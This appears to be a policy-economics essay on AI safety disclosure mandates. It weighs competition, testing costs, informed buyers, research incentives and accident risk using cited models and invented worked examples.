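SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by the end of January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. All six companies are large and established. A start-up with its first frontier model would have to find an assessor, negotiate access and wait while the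 assessor learned how its systems work. If regulators come to expect an assessor's report, that wait will be part of the start-up's approval lag.

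## Adding up the welfare effects

A disclosure law has costs and benefits that a measure of the lag leaves out. To compare them, write the change in welfare from a mandate as a sum:

ΔW = C + T + I − R − A.

C is the gain from earlier competition. T is what the entrant saves by not repeating tests, minus the cost of preparing evidence for publication. I is the value of better choices by informed buyers. R is what society loses if incumbents invest less, and A is the rise in expected accident harm. Any of the five can be negative. For example, C is negative if the mandate makes entrants wait, and A is negative if the mandate leads developers to make safer models.

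Some effects are hard to express in money. Bommasani and colleagues note that people often present privacy and free expression as conflicting with transparency. They also expect public disclosure to help governments, journalists and researchers hold developers to account. Accountability is included in the welfare sum only to the extent that it prevents accidents or helps buyers.

### Why a shorter lag is not in itself a gain

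Much of what users and the entrant gain from earlier competition comes from the incumbent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in each month of competition users gain $60 million from lower prices and wider choice, the incumbent loses $50 million, and the entrant earns $20 million. Society's net gain is $30 million a month, so counting only the users' gain would double the apparent benefit.

Society may gain very little from a new entrant if its model closely copies the incumbent's. For example, if users gain $10 million a month, the incumbent loses $28 million and the entrant earns $20 million, society gains $2 million a month. The entrant would pay up to $40 million to arrive two months sooner, although those two months are worth only $4 million to society. Rushing could therefore cost society up to $36 million on net, even if the model never caused an accident.

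Counting entrants is a similarly weak way to measure welfare. *Reputation, Disclosure, and the Scope of Entry* (Khachatryan and Lukyanov, 2025) models an incumbent that knows better than anyone else how cheaply it can respond to competition. A later entrant, which may see a public record of how the incumbent responded in an earlier market, chooses whether to enter zero, one or two markets. If entry costs are spread evenly over a range, publishing these records more often doesn't change the average number of markets entered. Welfare still changes, because an incumbent with a public record has a reason to cut its costs early to look capable, and lower costs lead to more output.

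In this model, the best policy can be to publish every record or to publish none, depending partly on whether the incumbent uses the same resources to respond in both markets. The model isn't about AI, but it shows that a disclosure law could help or harm the public even if the regulator sees no change in entry.

Price competition doesn't always help users either. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026) model two competing firms that adapt one provider's AI model with their own data and sell the result to consumers. Policies that push the two firms' prices down also reduce what each earns from improving its product, so quality can fall. These policies help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Policies that strengthen competition on quality, such as rules against misleading claims, always help consumers in this model. They also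 raise the provider's profit and lower the two firms' profits.

### What hidden quality costs buyers

The best evidence on informed AI buyers comes from an experiment by Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), reported in *When Life Gives You AI*. They recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, people could answer themselves or choose one of ten simulated AI systems to answer. A correct answer earned 30 coins.

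Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which was only partly informative because a third of the bad systems also scored well. One group, with nine bad systems, also saw the quality of each system's training data, so it could identify the good one with certainty.

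| Bad systems in ten | Information added | Extra coins per ten decisions | Extra correct answers in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Accuracy score | 36.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 | Accuracy score | 23.8 | 0.8 |
| 9 | Accuracy score | 8.0 (not statistically significant) | 0.3 |
| 9 | Accuracy score and data quality | 91.4 | 3.0 |

The score helped less as bad systems became more common, because a system with a good score was then less likely to be good. With three bad systems, eight systems had good scores and seven of those were good, so anyone who picked from the eight would be right about 81 percent of the time. With nine bad systems, four had good scores and only one of those was good, so anyone who picked from the four would be right 34 percent of the time. Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55 percent of the time on their own, so in that case people would have done better to answer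 themselves.

The accuracy scores didn't change how often people used AI, but they helped people choose better systems when they did. Even the people who could identify the good system with certainty used it only 57.7 percent of the time, and over the 30 decisions they earned an average of 147 fewer coins than if they had always used it.

These results support a positive value for I, but they don't show how large it would be under the current AI laws. Prices and sellers were fixed in the experiment, so no seller could improve a bad system or leave the market. Erlei and colleagues also measured quality by accuracy and training data, whereas California requires summaries of tests for catastrophic risk. A company choosing a model to write its software learns little from a biological weapons test. Even if the company understands the result, it may ignore the danger because others would bear most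 of the harm.

Disclosure also helps buyers only if they understand it and have a better alternative. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) gives the example of American home loans, where 50 different disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers and do not curb predatory lending. It adds that disclosing bad data practices puts little pressure on a developer if every competitor has the same practices.

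### How an openness mandate can raise prices

The incumbent can also respond to a mandate by changing its price. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could leave society worse off. Its model has an incumbent, an entrant, and a deployer that adapts one of the two firms' AI models into a product for users. The incumbent is alone in the first period and the entrant always arrives in the second, so the lag is fixed, and any change in welfare comes from prices, openness and the deployer's choices.

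The incumbent first chooses a fee w₁ for each unit of use, which can be high or low, and a level of openness η₁ between 0 and a maximum η̄. Openness covers whatever makes a model easier to adapt, including access to its weights and architecture, training recipes, tools, documentation and licence terms. The deployer then decides how much effort Q₁ to put into its product. Users use a better product more, and the units are chosen so that effort, quality and use are all equal to Q₁. If each unit of use brings in θ, the deployer's profit is

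(θ − w₁)Q₁ − cQ₁²/(1 + η₁),

where c sets the cost of adapting the model. The deployer earns most by choosing

Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁)/(2c).

A lower fee and greater openness therefore both lead to a better product.

In the second period, the deployer can stay with the incumbent or switch to the entrant. Both charge the low fee and are fully open, so it chooses the model that is cheaper to adapt. Its experience with the incumbent's model divides the cost of adapting that model again by 1 + kQ₁, where k measures how much the deployer learns from each unit of use. What the incumbent published in the first period divides the cost of adapting the entrant's model by 1 + η₁, because the deployer can reuse the published tools and recipes. The deployer stays if

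kQ₁ ≥ η₁,

or in words, if its private experience is worth at least as much as the public information.

The incumbent has three strategies worth considering:

- **Harvest:** charge the high fee, be fully open, and lose the deployer in the second period.
- **Defend:** charge the high fee and restrict openness just enough to keep the deployer.
- **Dominate:** charge the low fee, so that the deployer uses the model heavily and learns a lot. The incumbent can then be more open and still keep it.

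The table uses Xu and colleagues' formulas and their main numerical example (θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and maximum openness of 1.5). Welfare is the sum of the three firms' profits and the users' gain.

| Learning k | Incumbent's choice | First fee | Openness | Welfare without a mandate | Welfare with full openness required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 154.2 | 154.2 |
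| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 56.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 145.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 158.7 | 154.2 |

Under a full-openness mandate, the incumbent is certain to lose the deployer in the second period. It no longer has a reason to charge a low fee to build up the deployer's experience, so it always chooses Harvest. At k = 0.26, the first fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The deployer's effort in the first period falls from 5.42 to 3.13, although the model is slightly easier to adapt. Effort in the second period rises only from 13.55 to 14.06.

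The entrant gains 7.0 from this mandate, while the deployer loses 7.1, users lose 2.8 and the incumbent loses 1.7. Total welfare falls by about 3 percent. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

The trap is a narrow exception in this example. A mandate lowers welfare only when k is above about 0.257, and the loss is about 9 percent at k = 0.267, where the analysis stops. When k is between 0.192 and 0.257, the mandate raises welfare. At k = 0.20, it nearly triples welfare by ending the restriction on openness.

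Small changes to the assumptions can remove the loss. If some of the deployer's experience also helps it adapt the entrant's model, the incumbent finds it harder to keep the deployer by charging a low fee. In the example, a learning coefficient of about 0.005 for the entrant's model is enough to eliminate the loss. The loss also disappears if published material is at most two thirds as useful for adapting the entrant's model as in the main version. In a variant with a high fee of 2.25 and k = 0.26, adding a running cost of 0.25 per unit of use turns the loss into a gain.

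If entry is costly, the mandate's effect on welfare depends on the entry cost. A low cost makes a loss more likely, because the mandate brings in an entrant that has to pay it. At intermediate costs, an incumbent without a mandate may restrict openness to make entry unprofitable, then charge the high fee in the second period without a competitor. A mandate ends that monopoly, and in the main example welfare rises even after subtracting the entry cost.

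Full openness is also far broader than a duty to publish safety evidence, because it would cover weights, recipes and tools. A summary of danger tests and safeguards does little to help a deployer adapt an AI model. A weaker requirement may change nothing in the economic model. At k = 0.26, the incumbent already chooses openness of 1.41, so any minimum up to that level would leave its fee and customers unchanged. The trap is therefore a better argument against requiring open weights than against California's transparency reports.

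Xu and colleagues leave out safety benefits and the cost of compliance. They also point out that confidential reports to a regulator don't necessarily help the entrant the way publication does, though they don't show that confidential reporting would be better overall.

Their model holds the quality of the underlying AI models fixed, so it can't show whether an incumbent would spend less on research. The closest evidence for R is still the patent study in which firms that revealed more to competitors invested less. Patents reveal much more than safety reports do, so the effect on AI developers is probably smaller, but nobody has measured it.

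### Which accidents competition prevents

More competition may reduce some kinds of accident and increase others. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice. In the paper, an AI provider sells access to several competing firms, and failures damage those firms' reputations or lead to fines. Both the provider and the firms can make failures rarer by paying for more safety training.

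In this model, competition generally makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer failures has lower costs, so it can expand by taking business from its competitors. The provider may spend too little, because it can't charge for the full benefit of a safer model. A legal minimum for safety raises spending, but a strict one cuts profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

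Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. If an accident mainly harms strangers, customers have little reason to choose the safer supplier. The racing models suggest that such accidents could become more likely when developers learn they are almost level, and a public warning can have a similar effect if it makes a competitor hurry.

Other industries don't provide a figure for A that could be used for AI. Trial disclosure improved public health by some estimates and harmed it by others. Required trials for heart stents seem to have been worth the delay, which is a reason to worry about an entrant that saves time by testing less.

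### A ten-month lag cut to eight

The following calculation adds up all five terms for a mandate that cuts the lag from ten months to eight. All the amounts are invented. The incumbent releases its model on the same date as before, so the entrant arrives two months sooner. Each month of competition is worth $30 million to society, as in the first example.

The mandate also leads the incumbent to abandon a $20 million research project. Without the mandate, the project would have earned the incumbent $25 million and been worth another $35 million to users. With the entrant arriving sooner, the project would earn only $18 million, which is less than it costs. Finally, the chance of a $10 billion accident rises by 0.3 percentage points because the entrant hurries. In the table, the victims are assumed to be people who use neither model, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

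| | Users | Incumbent | Entrant | Third parties | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two more months of competition (C) | +120 | −100 | +40 | 0 | +60 |
| Testing saved, minus publication costs (T) | 0 | −3 | +8 | 0 | +5 |
| Better-informed buyers (I) | +15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +15 |
| Abandoned project (R) | −35 | −5 | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| Higher accident risk (A) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| Total | +100 | −108 | +48 | −30 | +10 |

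Society gains $10 million, a small difference between large and uncertain amounts. If accident risk rises by 0.5 points instead of 0.3, society loses $10 million. The gain also disappears if the incumbent abandons $25 million of similar research instead of $20 million.

More generally, suppose that the incumbent abandons x million dollars of research, that each dollar of it would have produced three dollars of benefits, and that accident risk rises by r percentage points. Then

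ΔW = 80 − 2x − 100r,

and the mandate breaks even when r = 0.8 − 0.02x.

| Research abandoned | Change in accident risk at which society breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | +0.8 points |
| $20 million | +0.4 points |
| $30 million | +0.2 points |
| $40 million | No change |
| $50 million | −0.2 points |

In the last row, the mandate is worthwhile only if it makes accidents less likely.

The break-even increase depends just as much on the size of the possible accident. With $20 million of research abandoned, it is 4 percentage points for an accident that does $1 billion of damage, 0.4 points for $10 billion, and 0.04 points for $100 billion. Nobody can estimate the probability of a rare AI accident to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, so for the largest accidents this calculation can't show whether a mandate is worthwhile.

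Even with the lag fixed at eight months, the result also depends on how the entrant saved the two months. If it reused the incumbent's tests and they exposed a fault that its own tests would have missed, accident risk might fall by 0.1 points, and society would gain $50 million. If it skipped tests to catch up and risk rose by 0.6 points, society would lose $20 million.

A mandate that doesn't shorten the lag could raise welfare more than the one in the table. Suppose the entrant saves the same money on testing but no calendar time, because it would have prepared those tests while building its model anyway. Society then gains nothing from earlier competition, but the incumbent keeps its research project and accident risk doesn't change. Cheaper testing and better-informed buyers are worth $20 million to society, twice the total gain when the lag fell to eight months.

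The lag could also fall to eight months because the incumbent releases its model two months late while the entrant's date stays the same. If the incumbent's model is worth $120 million a month to its maker and users before a competitor arrives, society loses up to $240 million, far more than any benefit in the table.

### Who gains and who loses

In the worked example, users gain the most and the incumbent loses the most. The incumbent would oppose this mandate and the entrant would support it, but both would take the same positions even if accident risk rose by 0.5 points and society lost overall. Their lobbying is therefore weak evidence of whether the mandate is a good idea. Users might not support it strongly, because their $100 million gain is only $2 each across 50 million people.

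Third parties lose $30 million in expectation and get nothing in return. If the entrant had to pay for any accident it caused, it would bear that expected loss and have a reason to test more carefully. But a developer can't pay for damage beyond what it owns, so some of the risk would stay with the public. A government might also give more weight to harm to people who never chose the risk than to a price cut for users. If it counted that harm double, the $10 million net gain would become a $20 million net loss.

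A leading developer may be the incumbent for one model and the entrant for the next. If it spent equal time in each role, it would lose $108 million as the incumbent and gain $48 million as the entrant, an average loss of $30 million per model. A start-up that is always behind would gain on every model it survived to release.
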